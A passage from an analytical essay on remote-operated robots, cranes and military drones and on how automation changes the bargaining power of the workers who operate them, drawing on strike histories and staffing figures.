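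Ali Pour and colleagues show that humanoid teleoperation is far from saving labour. They tested a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, on a working construction site in California. A seated operator controlled the robot's arms and hands with a headset that tracked the operator's own, and used foot pedals to make it walk, turn and squat. Two people, only one of whom had used virtual reality before, did each of two tasks ten times.

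| Task | Success | Time by robot | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a tool about four metres and put it in a bin | 100% | 72 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Paint a sheet of paper with a roller | 80% | 149 seconds | 47 seconds |

Most of the failed paint jobs happened because the robot had not gripped the roller firmly. Its motors also overheated in longer sessions.

One operator therefore needed about three times as long as a worker with a roller, and 18 times as long as a worker carrying a tool. If operators earned a quarter of the local wage, as in the Tokyo stores, painting by robot would cost slightly less than painting by hand, and carrying tools by robot would cost over four times as much as carrying them by hand, excluding the price of the robot. The method may still make sense for dangerous work. Otherwise, a builder would have little reason to use it except to collect recordings.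 Ali Pour and colleagues plan to publish theirs for training autonomous robots.

The newcomer to virtual reality succeeded just as often as the experienced user but took about a third longer. Two people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that a company could replace operators of such robots quickly. Under the stoppage model, workers who can be replaced quickly have little leverage.

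### Leverage that falls with use

When coal miners went on strike, the supply of coal stopped, and the mine could not use the coal they had already dug to replace their labor. When an operator folds shirts through a NEO robot, 1X keeps a recording of how to fold them. If the operators later strike, the company can go on training its software with the recordings it already has.

The operators' leverage should be greatest at the beginning, when 1X has few recordings and has promised investors and customers a robot that improves. A strike at that point would delay the robot's development as well as customers' household chores. The operators could also bargain over the recordings, for example by demanding a payment each time 1X trains a new model on their work. Hollywood actors won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of themselves in 2023, after a strike of almost four months. But the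 actors were famous and had a strong union, while 1X can recruit operators straight from high school and can increasingly train its robots on videos of other people.

The immediate damage from a strike would be small, because owners would do their own chores and 1X would lose little revenue. Suppose 10,000 subscribers each use an operator for an hour a day. That takes 70,000 hours of work a week, or 1,750 full-time operators. If they all stopped and 1X refunded every subscription in full, it would lose about $166,000 a day, or $95 per striker. A junior operator earns at least $200 a day, so the company would save more in wages than it lost in fees.

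NEO does not yet threaten citizen leverage, because most housework is unpaid and refusing to do it would not bring down a government. But if robots that learned their skills in homes spread through factories and warehouses, they would reduce the number of people whose refusal to work could stop production. 1X's robots have begun stocking parts for the workers at its own factory, where more than 200 people work.

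### What could keep the operators in work

A company with a growing fleet may hire more operators even as better software makes each robot more independent. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that operators work 40 hours a week and are always busy. The second assumption is less unrealistic here than for robotaxis, because 1X can spread out sessions that owners book in advance.

| Robots | Help per robot per day | Operators employed |
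|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60 minutes | 1,750 |
| 100,000 | 60 minutes | 17,500 |
| 100,000 | 6 minutes | 1,750 |
| 100,000 | 1 minute | 290 |

1X wants the capacity to build more than 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. The industry shipped over 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, which cites the market researcher Counterpoint. But shipments overstate the demand for operators. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 and only a few thousand were doing any work. Buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment.

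Robots' need for human help may also fall slowly because some failures are rare. A robot soon meets common problems many times, but it may find a cat asleep on the laundry only once a year. Suppose that the failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data (an invented rule, though diminishing returns of some kind are normal). Cutting failures to a tenth would then take 100 times as much data. A fleet ten times as large, with ten times the data, would have about a third as many failures per robot, so it would need about three times as many operators. The number of operators would begin to fall only when the fleet grew more slowly.

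Owners will also ask for new tasks. A robot that can do laundry still needs operators to train it to cook, and a company that sells a general-purpose machine has good reason to keep adding chores. Each new skill makes some operators important again for a time, although that time may be shorter than the last if the model can reuse its earlier training.

Robots also wear out. 1X rates NEO's drives for two million movements under normal load but only 100,000 at three times that load. A joint that made a loaded movement every five seconds for four hours a day would reach the normal limit in just under two years and the heavy-load limit in five weeks. A worn joint may respond differently from the one the software learned on, so an operator might have to help again with a chore the robot could already do alone. The operator cannot replace the joint, so wear creates more lasting work for mechanics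 than for operators. Hardware is delaying other companies too. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla postponed customer deliveries of its humanoid, Optimus, because of problems with its hands, durability and AI.

These limits could keep thousands of operators employed for a long time, but they do less to preserve the operators' leverage. The software would handle the ordinary work, so a strike would interrupt only the exceptions. Operators would still have leverage where an exception could stop other activity, as when a stranded robotaxi blocks a street, but a home robot failing to fold a shirt rarely has such consequences.

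### AI that directs human workers

Physical work may be automated without a stage of remote operation. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will first direct human workers, and that robots will replace them only later. Workers would carry phones or wear cameras and microphones. AI would watch what they did, tell them how to do it better, redesign the work of whole factories and coordinate large projects minute by minute.

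The argument is that when AI can run a building site, there may still be far too few capable robots to staff it. Robots take years to manufacture in large numbers, and AI can plan and explain work without a robot body. Data on physical tasks are also expensive to collect, while records of office work are plentiful. Plenty of people will be available to do the physical work, including office workers whose jobs AI has taken.

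In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with workers twice as productive, firms organised three times as well, and twice as many people doing manual work. The threefold gain is the most doubtful because it comes from comparing the best firms with the average, and the best firms may also have better machines, locations or customers, which advice alone cannot provide.

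Physical work would still be spread among a very large number of people, possibly more than today, so citizens would keep the leverage that comes from being able to halt the economy by staying home. But each worker would have less bargaining power. If AI can talk a beginner through a skilled job, employers can replace an electrician more easily, and former office workers would compete for the work. A manager with a camera on every worker could also spot the start of a strike more easily.

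Each account fits some kinds of work better. Remote operation already runs commercially in Tokyo's shops and on American streets, where the machines have a narrow task and mostly operate on their own. The evidence favours people over robots for more varied work. A humanoid took 18 times as long as a person to put away a tool, and Agility Robotics, which Nexithon Technologies credits with the longest commercial record in humanoids, had revenue of only $174,362 in the first half of 2026. A phone that gives instructions also costs far less than a $20,000 robot that runs for four hours on a charge. There is less evidence, however, for gains as large as Forethought predicts. Software already assigns jobs to couriers and warehouse staff, but that does not show it could make most manual workers twice as productive.

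Workers directed by AI might also train the robots that replace them. 1X used 900 hours of video filmed from a person's point of view to teach NEO new movements, and a thousand workers wearing cameras would record more than that in an hour. Unlike NEO's operators, these workers would still be numerous enough to refuse the cameras together.

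## Strikes by small groups: air traffic controllers and crane operators

Air traffic controllers and crane operators are fairly small workforces, but they can hold up a large part of an economy because a pilot cannot wait long for permission to land and a container ship loses money every day it sits outside a port. Operators who fold shirts by remote control have little bargaining power because a household can wait for its laundry.

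Air traffic controllers are included here only as a comparison, because they follow aircraft on screens and tell pilots where to fly, but the pilots steer. Crane operators at some ports do operate their machines remotely, from an office.

### The controllers' strike of 1981

The Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO), the American controllers' union, went on strike on 3 August 1981. According to Airways, it wanted a 32-hour week and pay rises worth $600 million over three years, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had offered $40 million. About 11,400 of the 17,272 controllers walked out, according to the NTSB's *Air Traffic Control System*.

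Federal law forbids government employees to strike. President Reagan had once led a strike as president of the actors' union, but he argued that public services were different from private industry because "government cannot close down the assembly line". He gave the striking controllers 48 hours to return to work and then dismissed 11,345 of them, according to the ABA Journal article *August 5, 1981*. Their union, PATCO, lost its legal right to represent controllers in October 1981.

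The government kept air traffic moving with about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had stayed at work and 900 from the armed forces, according to UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike*. This workforce, about a third of the normal size, could handle between 75% and 83% of the airlines' earlier schedule.

Rebuilding the workforce took far longer. An FAA executive told Congress in 2008 that the workforce was fully staffed again by 1992, after almost 28,000 people had entered the agency's screening programme (Jetwhine, 2026). Replacement therefore took about 11 years, which should have given the controllers enormous leverage under the stoppage model. They lost because the daily loss fell within weeks to about a fifth of traffic, and the government was willing to bear that for as long as necessary.

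Owners of remotely operated machines could do much the same by keeping only their busiest districts or sites open. A strike by two-thirds of the operators may therefore stop much less than two-thirds of the service.

Strikers also risk making enemies of the people who replace them. *FAA Staffing* (1986), a report by the government's audit office (GAO), surveyed the new workforce five years after the strike. It found that 60% of the controllers and 85% of the managers surveyed opposed rehiring any of the strikers, partly because of the effect on morale. The public had not been much friendlier. The writer Gregory Pardlo, whose father was one of the strikers, thought that stranded passengers blamed the union.

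### Absences during two government shutdowns

On 25 January 2019, the 35th day of a government shutdown, a small number of absent air traffic controllers disrupted flights along the US East Coast. Controllers were among 800,000 federal employees who had gone unpaid. Six of the 13 controllers due at a centre near Washington stayed away, according to Theodorou (2019). A centre in Jacksonville, Florida, was also short of staff.

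Controllers at these centres divide the sky into sectors. NYCAviation's *What Did and Didn’t Happen at LaGuardia Today?* (2019) explains that the centres had to combine sectors, which reduced the number of aircraft they could accept. The FAA then stopped flights bound for New York's LaGuardia airport for an hour and 22 minutes, according to AJOT. Afterwards, delays there averaged 86 minutes, and Delta alone reported 200 late flights across the region.

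Hours later, President Trump announced a deal to reopen the government for three weeks. AIN (2019) mentions reports that the delays had played a part in the decision. That is plausible, since the head of the airline JetBlue had warned the day before that the situation was close to a "tipping point". But the Senate had also voted down two rival funding bills that same day, which pushed its leaders into new talks, and federal workers were missing their second pay packet. The absences clearly caused the delays and may have hastened the deal by a few days, but given the other pressures, it is impossible to say that they caused the deal.

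There is no good evidence that the controllers had organised their absences. Their new union said it did not condone such action, and the FAA reported "a slight increase in sick leave". People who have not been paid for five weeks may stay at home because they cannot afford childcare or petrol.

The system survived the loss of 11,400 controllers in 1981, but a handful of absences caused serious trouble in 2019, mostly because the FAA had less notice. In 1981 it knew that a strike was likely and could cut the schedule in advance, but in 2019 it learned of the shortage on the morning itself. Controllers also qualify for a particular piece of airspace, so a controller from Chicago cannot simply take over a screen in Washington. A small group can therefore do a lot of damage in a few hours but much less over several months, once managers have adjusted.

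The shutdown of autumn 2025 is a better test of the political effect, because the disruption went on for weeks. About 13,000 controllers had to work without pay. In early October, the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said that staff shortages were causing 53% of delays, compared with about 5% normally, according to Fortune (2025). If delays from other causes stayed the same, the total had roughly doubled. More than 8,000 flights ran late on 26 October, according to New India Abroad (2025). On 31 October, the FAA reported shortages at nearly half of the 30 busiest airports, with 80% of controllers absent in the New York area, according to KSL's *Air traffic control absences surge, hitting almost half of major US airports*.

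Controllers were already absent in October, but the shutdown lasted until 12 November, which suggests that their absences alone could not end it. By then the government had ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 large airports, by about 4% at first and by up to 10% later, according to International Airport Review. Many of the thousands of cancellations in November therefore resulted from that order, which the government gave because of the absences. Food aid for about 42 million people had also been interrupted, which put separate pressure on Congress.

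### How a remote-controlled crane works

A container terminal has two main kinds of crane. Ship-to-shore cranes stand on the quay and lift containers on and off ships. Yard cranes straddle the stacks of containers behind the quay and load trucks from them. Many yard cranes run on rails, which makes them easier to automate.

In an automated yard, software selects the container, drives the crane along its rails and lowers a frame that locks onto the container's corners. The crane can carry the container across the stack without help. When it has to put the container on a truck, an operator in an office usually takes over, because the truck may have stopped slightly out of place and its driver may be nearby. The operator watches through cameras and guides the last part of the descent with a joystick. Sensors measure the load's position, and the control system reduces its swing.

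Harold Daggett, president of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the dockers' union on the American East and Gulf Coasts, said these cranes were 95% automated until "the last six feet", according to FreightWaves' *Union, employers resume war of words in East Coast port contract dispute*. If that means an operator is busy for 5% of a crane's working time, the fan-out formula gives a ceiling of 20 cranes per operator, or 14 at a manageable workload. Daggett was arguing against the cranes, so his percentage shouldn't be treated as a measurement. Trucks also arrive in bunches, so an operator could handle even fewer cranes in practice. The Journal of Commerce (2024) reports only that one docker can operate several yard cranes at once, as dockers in Virginia have done since 2014.

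Remote crane work combines supervisory control with short spells of teleoperation, much like the work of the operators who pick up dropped cans in Tokyo. But a dropped container is more serious than a dropped can, and trucks queue up quickly.

Employers say the cranes create work. *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024), by the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which bargains for the ports and shipping lines, describes a terminal that could once handle 775,000 containers. After the terminal installed modern yard cranes, its volume nearly doubled and hours worked rose equally. But some of the cargo may have come from other ports, whose dockers then lost hours. The example also cannot show what would happen once a terminal has no room to grow.

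### Rotterdam in 2016

Dockers in Rotterdam had already faced a bigger change in 2015, when two highly automated container terminals opened on reclaimed land at the mouth of the port. At one of them, operators controlled even the ship-to-shore cranes from an office. The union FNV feared that the port would lose about 800 container jobs as cargo moved to the new terminals.

In January 2016 the dockers stopped work at the container terminals for 24 hours, in the port's first big strike for 13 years. Later that year, the employers agreed to avoid compulsory redundancies until the middle of 2020 and to let older workers reduce their hours. Talks had begun before the strike, so the strike probably strengthened the dockers' position in negotiating a deal that both sides already wanted.

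The employers kept their remote-controlled cranes. The agreement protected existing workers' jobs for about four years, after which terminals could employ fewer people. It was a decent settlement for a 58-year-old docker, but it did little for the leverage of the next generation, who would be fewer in number when they next made demands.

### The East Coast strike of 2024

The ILA aimed to protect the jobs themselves. On 1 October 2024, about 45,000 of its members stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas. Analysts at the bank JPMorgan had estimated that a strike would cost the American economy between $3.8 billion and $4.5 billion a day, which comes to at least $84,000 for each striker. (Some of that is only delayed, since a ship that waits three days still unloads its cargo in the end.)

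The strike ended after three days, when employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years, up from nearly 50% just before it began. The White House had also pressed them to pay more, so the strike was not the only reason for the higher offer. The two sides postponed the issue of automation and settled it in January 2025, a week before the union's deadline for a second strike. Members approved the contract by nearly 99%, according to Fortune (2025).

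USMX's *Master Contract* runs until 30 September 2030. The top basic wage rises in steps from $39 an hour to $63, and has stood at $54 since October 2026. The main rules on machines are these:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and equipment | Banned, with "fully-automated" meaning "devoid of human interaction" |
| Remote ship-to-shore cranes | Banned at every port |
| New yard cranes | Remote control allowed, but an operator represented by the union must control both vertical and horizontal movement |
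| Staffing of new yard cranes | At least one operator per crane while the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time |
| Staffing when only ships are being served | Local negotiation, subject to approval by the union and the employers' alliance |
| Yard cranes already in use | Existing staffing continues |

The contract permits teleoperation of new yard cranes but largely rules out supervisory control. Each operator can run only one crane at a time, however good the software becomes. A terminal with 30 new cranes working around the clock would need about 126 operators under this rule, but about 25 if each could look after five cranes. The contract also keeps out offshore operators, even without a law on where operators must be located, because whoever runs a crane must be in the union's bargaining unit.

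The previous contract already prohibited fully automated terminals and allowed partial automation only with protections for workers, according to S&P Global (2023). The strike's most important addition is probably the minimum of one operator per crane, since individual dockers had been running several cranes at a time.

An employer that wants to introduce new equipment has to give notice and negotiate with the local union for up to 120 days. If they fail to agree, the dispute goes to a national committee and then to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. The process could take more than seven months, which slows automation, but the union has no absolute veto.

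An operator that breaks the rules has to pay $10,000 a day. At the top basic wage, staffing one post for 24 hours costs about $1,300, so a terminal that illegally removed eight such posts would save more in wages than it paid in penalties. Dockers may also withhold their labour from an operator that refuses to acknowledge a violation, which is a stronger sanction.

Employers also gained from the deal. Lloyd's List quotes a terminal executive named Leech, who said they had accepted "no functional, real automation" in return for a clear path to more efficient technology. Leech expected terminals to have drivers operate some equipment remotely, though not ship-to-shore cranes. Once the operators work from an office and the cranes have the sensors, a future contract could assign more cranes to each operator at fairly low cost. Employers have in effect agreed to pay for the operators until 2030.

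### How the terms have worked since

The first big dispute arose in Virginia, where the ILA sued the Virginia Port Authority, a state agency, in August 2025 over automated yard cranes at its Norfolk terminal. WHRO (2025) reports that the union argued the port had installed the cranes without consulting it, and asked the court to stop the authority from interfering with the contract.

Virginia does not let state agencies bargain with unions, so the port authority had set up a separate company to employ the dockers and sign the contract. The authority bought the cranes and then argued, among other things, that the contract did not bind it. A federal judge dismissed the suit in early 2026, according to Chirls in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*. The grounds were largely technical and the union can file again, so the court has not decided whether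 a port can use such an arrangement to escape the rules.

Meanwhile, the cranes have stayed, and Progressive Railroading's *Virginia port reaches terminal modernization milestone* reported further progress at the port in November 2026. Even a strict contract with an employer can leave a gap if another organisation owns the machines. Companies that run robots through contractors in other countries would have far more room to use this gap than a port does.

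Daggett does not think the matter is settled. In ILA's *With Labor Day Fast Approaching in September* (2026), he warned members that automation was "around the corner" and urged them to move more containers per hour, so that employers would have less reason to replace them. At a conference in Lisbon in November 2025, he called for dockers around the world to strike against companies that automate any port, according to Spencer (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, which opposes the idea. Such a strike would be very hard to organise, but the reasoning is sound, because a shipping company that automates in one country can use the savings to outlast a strike in another.

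### The port guards of California

An even smaller group came close to stopping much of the country's trade in November 2026. About 250 security guards at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach had been negotiating for more than a year. *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal as LA-Long Beach Port Strike* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the guards control the gates at six terminals, which handle about 85% of Long Beach's cargo and a third of Los Angeles's. These figures come from the employers, but the trade associations that pleaded for a settlement evidently took the threat seriously.

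The guards make up about 2% of the union's workforce at the two ports. They reached a tentative deal on 21 November, hours after their last contract extension ran out, according to *Southern California port employers, watchmen union reach tentative deal* (Coglianese, 2026). The guards still had to vote on it.

The guards' position explains only part of their power. Terminals could probably find 250 other people to watch the gates within weeks, but employers worried that thousands of dockers and clerks, who have separate contracts, would refuse to cross the guards' picket lines. If remote operation eventually reduces the number of dockers and clerks, future guards will have fewer people to call on, and a remote operator in another building or country does not have to cross a picket line.

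### Rio Tinto's control centre in Perth

The Australian iron-ore industry shows how remote operation can grow where no union contract limits it. In 2010 the mining company Rio Tinto opened an operations centre in Perth, where about 400 people eventually coordinated mines, railways and ports in the Pilbara, a thinly populated region about 1,500 kilometres to the north. Rio Tinto had run driverless trucks in the Pilbara since 2008, and by 2019 driverless trains carried its ore to the coast.

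The 400 people in Perth mostly supervise. Software drives the trucks and trains, while controllers plan the traffic, watch for faults and deal with exceptions. Another 10,000 or more employees still work in the business, many of them at the mines, where they drill, blast, maintain machines and repair track. The 400 have therefore not replaced the whole workforce, but its output depends on them.

Their potential leverage looks very large. Rio Tinto ships more than 300 million tonnes of Pilbara ore a year. At an assumed price of $100 a tonne, a complete stoppage would delay about $82 million of sales a day, or more than $200,000 for each person in the centre. The comparable figure for Waymo's assistants was nearly $4,000. The actual loss would be lower, because stockpiles at the ports would keep some shipments going at first and ore left in the ground could still be sold later.

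No strike there appears to have tested this. Rio Tinto had moved most of its Pilbara workforce from union agreements to individual contracts in the early 1990s, long before the centre opened, which left no union strong enough to demand a minimum number of staff per train or truck. Australian law also protects strikers only while they are negotiating a new collective agreement, and the national labour tribunal can halt a strike that threatens serious damage to the economy. A stoppage that cost $82 million a day would be a strong candidate for such an order, because governments have more reason to forbid strikes by small groups that can do more damage.

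### Why some groups won

| Group | Time to replace them | Law on strikes | Union cover | Outside support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers, 1981 | Partial cover at once, full workforce after about 11 years | Illegal | National, but a third did not strike | Little | Mass dismissal |
| Controllers, 2019 and 2025 | No substitutes on the day | Illegal, though sick leave is allowed | Union disowned the absences in 2019 | Airlines wanted the shutdowns to end | Shutdowns ended, for several reasons |
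| Rotterdam dockers, 2016 | Probably months | Legal | Strong | Unclear | Job guarantee to 2020 |
| East Coast dockers, 2024 | Probably months | Legal, but a president can seek an 80-day pause | Every major port on two coasts | President Biden and President-elect Trump | 62% rise and staffing rules |
| California guards, 2026 | Probably weeks | Legal | Small branch of a large union | Thousands of dockers | Tentative deal |
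| Rio Tinto's Perth staff | Unknown, probably months | Legal only during bargaining | Weak | Untested | No known strike |

The time it takes to replace workers explains surprisingly little about how their strikes end. The controllers of 1981 were the hardest to replace, yet they suffered the worst defeat. The California guards were probably the easiest to replace, and they seem to have won a deal.

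The law made more difference. Reagan could dismiss the controllers because their strike was illegal. President Biden could have asked a court to send the dockers back to work for 80 days, but publicly declined. In December 2024 Trump also took the union's side on automation. With both the outgoing and incoming presidents against them, employers had little hope that the government would step in to stop a second strike.

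The ILA's contract covers every major port on two coasts, so a shipping line could not avoid the strike by sailing to Savannah instead of New York. It could divert some cargo to the Pacific, but only slowly and at a high price. Waymo's remote assistants have no common union to stop the company from moving their work between centres during a strike.

### Who gained

The dockers' victory mainly benefited dockers. Daggett valued the new contract at $35 billion, nearly twice as much as the last one, according to The Maritime Executive. If employers passed the whole increase on to customers, it would cost each American about $50 over six years. Few people would notice, and one could think it a fair price for keeping tens of thousands of well-paid jobs. But the public got nothing else for it, and shop workers or drivers who face automation cannot protect themselves by shutting a port.

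The failed strike of 1981 had wider effects than the successful one. Afterward, private employers became more willing to dismiss strikers and replace them permanently. Historians disagree about how much of this was due to Reagan's example and how much to high unemployment and foreign competition, but workers outside aviation probably lost some leverage because the strike failed.

The absences of 2019 came closest to helping the public, because all 800,000 unpaid employees, and everyone who relied on their services, shared the controllers' interest in reopening the government. But the absences could not determine which side gave way. In 2019 Trump reopened the government without the money he had demanded for a border wall, and in 2025 a group of Senate Democrats gave way without getting the extension of health-insurance subsidies they had wanted. Grounded flights put pressure on both sides,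 and the side that minds them more concedes first, whatever most voters want.

A clearer case comes from South Africa. In April 2008 a Chinese ship, the *An Yue Jiang*, arrived off Durban with ammunition for the government of Zimbabwe, which was attacking its opponents after an election. The dockers' union refused to unload the ship. A court also blocked the cargo from crossing the country, and the ship sailed away. Whether the ammunition reached Zimbabwe by another route is disputed. The dockers asked for nothing for themselves and were trying to protect people in another country who could not have stopped the ship.

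The dockers' action took conscience, a strong union and sympathetic courts. They also had to know what was on board, which a journalist had revealed before they acted. A crane operator in an office sees a steel box through a camera, and the software that picks the next box doesn't have to show anyone what is inside.

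## The crews who fly American military drones

The crews of American military drones often watch a person for days before killing them, whereas a docker who moves containers by remote control may never learn what is inside. If knowing the consequences made operators more willing to refuse orders, these crews should be among the hardest to command. They have also been in short supply for most of the past two decades, which should give them leverage.

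### From the runway to the strike

The US Air Force prefers the term "remotely piloted aircraft". *Consolidating the Revolution* (Deptula, 2017) explains that the older official name, "unmanned aircraft", misled people into thinking the machines flew themselves. The main armed types have been the Predator, which the Air Force retired in 2018, and the larger Reaper.

An armed drone takes off from a runway in or near the war zone. A launch crew there controls it over a direct radio link, because the satellite connection to the United States adds too much delay for takeoff and landing, according to U.S. Air Forces Central. Mechanics also have to be there. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Behind the Scenes With Predator* describes 64 people who maintained Predators around the clock at Balad in Iraq.

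Once the drone is in the air, a crew in the United States takes over by satellite. GAO's *Air Force* (2014) explains that this keeps most of the staff at home and lets a pilot switch from one part of the world to another without traveling. The pilot, normally an officer, flies the aircraft. An enlisted sensor operator works the cameras and holds a laser on the target to guide the missile.

The video also goes to analysts at other bases. One of them, called a screener, types observations into a chat channel that the pilot and sensor operator can read. A mission coordinator, usually on the same base as the crew, talks to them by headset and makes sure they do not miss anything important.

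The crew needs a commander's approval to fire, and lawyers sometimes take part in the decision. In CIA operations, civilian officials authorise the strike. The pilot is still formally responsible for any attack the drone carries out.

A mistaken attack in Afghanistan in February 2010 shows how little of this process one person controls. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011), a Predator was following three vehicles as they approached American soldiers. The screener in Florida, a contractor, reported men with "possible weapons". She also reported children, whom she later described as adolescents, and said the vehicles had turned away from the soldiers. The pilot in Nevada passed the information to the Army unit, whose captain ordered a strike that killed at least 15 civilians. The screener had no direct contact with the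 captain and was surprised to learn of the attack.

The drone crew could have prevented the deaths only by persuading the captain that the vehicles were harmless. Refusing to shoot would not have prevented them, because Army helicopters fired the missiles.

Analysts have some influence of this kind, but they can raise a crew's suspicions more easily than they can ease them. One told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (*Reaping the rewards*, 2015) that crews interpreted anything a screener wrote "in the most hostile way", and that a screener's words were hard to take back. Another said that video analysts could call off a strike in some circumstances. But when events moved quickly, the crew might stop consulting the screener.

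### Ten pilots for one patrol

The Air Force measures its drone operations in combat air patrols. One patrol keeps a drone over an area day and night, with each aircraft staying until its replacement arrives. *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (Norton, 2016) reports that each Predator or Reaper patrol is allotted ten pilots and ten sensor operators. Since 4.2 people can fill a post around the clock, more than half the allotment covers leave, administration, training and other time away from the controls.

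Two people operate each drone on patrol, which is half a machine per operator. In Manila, each operator looks after about 21 store robots. Flying the drones remotely saves no labour at the controls, but it keeps the pilot out of danger.

Norton offers a more generous comparison, with the crew of one large aircraft. An AC-130H gunship carries 14 people and an E-8C radar plane carries 21 to 34, and neither can stay in the air continuously. By that comparison, 20 people is fairly few for a permanent patrol.

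### Where the figure of 168 comes from

The Air Force has estimated that it takes 168 people to keep a Predator drone in the air for a day. That estimate often appears beside a figure of fewer than 100 people for an F-16 fighter mission. The Los Angeles Times published both figures in December 2011. It attributed the Predator figure to the Air Force without naming a document or an official, and gave no separate source for the F-16 figure.

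Other estimates suggest that 168 is about right. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives about 170 people for a Predator or Reaper patrol. In 2014 the Air Force wing based at Creech in Nevada put it at roughly 180, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A more detailed breakdown in The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) adds up to 212:

| Role | People for one 24-hour patrol |
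|---|---|
| Pilots, including the launch crew | 14 |
| Sensor operators, including the launch crew | 14 |
| Mission coordinators | 10 |
| Maintenance | 77 |
| Video analysis | 30 |
| Signals intelligence | 12 |
| Weapons and tactics | 16 |
| Leadership | 39 |

Only 28 of the 212 people fly the drone or work its cameras. Some estimates of the total are much lower because they leave out most of the others. In *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning for Its UAVs* (2018), an Air Force general says it takes about ten people to operate a drone at any given time, compared with about 1.5 for each crewed aircraft.

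The comparison with the F-16 is misleading because it sets a whole day of Predator operations against a single F-16 mission, which usually lasts a few hours. The Predator figure also covers several aircraft (four in The Guardian's breakdown), all the shifts, and the analysts who study the video. The newspaper did not say whether the F-16 figure included any analysts.

The ranking reverses on a rough count of people per daily flying hour. The Predator needs 168 people for 24 hours in the air, or seven for each daily flying hour. If an F-16 mission takes 100 people and lasts four hours (an assumed figure), and those people support one mission a day, the F-16 needs 25. The same 100 people would have to support almost four missions a day to match the Predator.

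The figures don't support the common claim that drones need more people than fighters for the same amount of flying. But an hour of flying isn't equivalent in the two aircraft, because an F-16 fighter is faster and carries more bombs, while a Predator drone is better at watching a house.

The number of people needed to fly drones counts against the idea that a handful of people could control a country with today's drones. The Air Force needed 168 people per patrol, or about 11,000 to keep 65 drones on patrol. That is a small force for a superpower, but it can watch only 65 areas at once. A government that wanted to watch 1,000 areas would need 168,000 people, which is more than all the willing enforcers in the recruitment model. Drones can also do little to hold a street or arrest anyone, so the government would still need soldiers or police on the ground.

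### Plans to need fewer people

The Air Force has long hoped to improve these ratios. *AF UAS Flight Plan 2009-2047* (Mathewson 2009), a set of official slides, compared drones with container cranes. It said that a conventional port had four operators for each crane, while an automated port had one operator for every six cranes. Mathewson calculated that 50 patrols needed 570 pilots. If one pilot could fly up to four aircraft, 250 pilots would be enough, and automating half of the patrols would cut the number to 150.

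The slides gave 2012 as the date for the first step, but the Air Force was still allotting ten pilots to each patrol in 2016. Even if it had reached the final target, it would have needed only 420 fewer pilots, or 5% of the about 8,400 people staffing the 50 patrols.

The Global Hawk, a large unarmed spy drone, shows that automating the flying still leaves work for many people. Its pilot has no control stick and tells the autopilot where to go. Deptula, a retired general who once oversaw Air Force intelligence, wrote in 2017 that one pilot could fly three of them, although the Air Force had not used this capacity. A Global Hawk patrol still needed about 260 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. About 160 of them analysed images, and they had more to look at as the sensors improved.

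Software that analyses video could therefore replace far more people than software that flies the drones. By 2015 the Air Force was collecting 1,100 hours of video a day from drones and other aircraft, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The private firms tracking terror targets at heart of US drone wars* (2015). Deptula recommends automating much of this analysis, while leaving decisions to kill with people. That would remove many of the people who might notice a mistaken identification. One analyst gave the Bureau the example of mistaking a woman carrying a broom for a fighter.

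### Shortage and strain

Demand for drones grew faster than the Air Force could train crews. In its 2014 report, GAO counted one patrol in 2001, 15 in 2007 and 57 in 2012. The number of pilots rose from about 400 in 2008 to 1,366 in December 2013, but the Air Force needed 1,600. It recruited 110 new drone pilots in the 2013 financial year, against a target of 179.

The Air Force made up for the shortage by working its crews harder. Most units had between 7 and 8.5 pilots for each patrol instead of 10, and some fell to 6. Headquarters officials admitted that even 10 was probably too few, because the study that produced that figure had left out tasks such as launching and landing the aircraft. They sometimes turned down commanders' requests for more drones, saying crews were overstretched, but the Joint Staff, which settles such disputes at the Pentagon, overruled some of those refusals. The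 shortage therefore only weakly limited how much the drones flew.

GAO held ten group discussions with pilots for the 2014 report. In eight groups, pilots said they found the work rewarding, but in all ten they said fighting a war from home made their lives worse. A pilot might take part in a killing and then drive home to the family, often without being allowed to talk about it. Some said they would prefer six months abroad, with a clear end, to three or more years of fighting from home.

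GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) found many of the same problems six years later. GAO held 14 group discussions with 105 pilots and sensor operators at three bases. In 12 groups, participants said they had trouble getting enough sleep, partly because their shifts changed every five to eight weeks. One described sleeping two to four hours a night. In 13 groups, participants said witnessing or causing violence had harmed them psychologically.

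GAO acknowledges that the participants do not represent all crews. People with complaints may also have been more eager to talk. On the other hand, health officials at one base said that crews often hid how little they slept. Some participants agreed, saying they did not want to be grounded and leave their colleagues with the extra work.

The shortage also remained. In September 2019 the Air Force had 1,320 pilots for 1,652 funded posts in its Predator and Reaper force, a gap of 20%. The gap for sensor operators was 28%.

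### What scarcity won

American service members cannot legally strike, and dedicated drone pilots owe the Air Force six years of service after their initial training. They can put pressure on the Air Force mainly by leaving when that time is up. Training a replacement takes about a year, and training becomes harder when many leave at once, because the instructors come from experienced crews.

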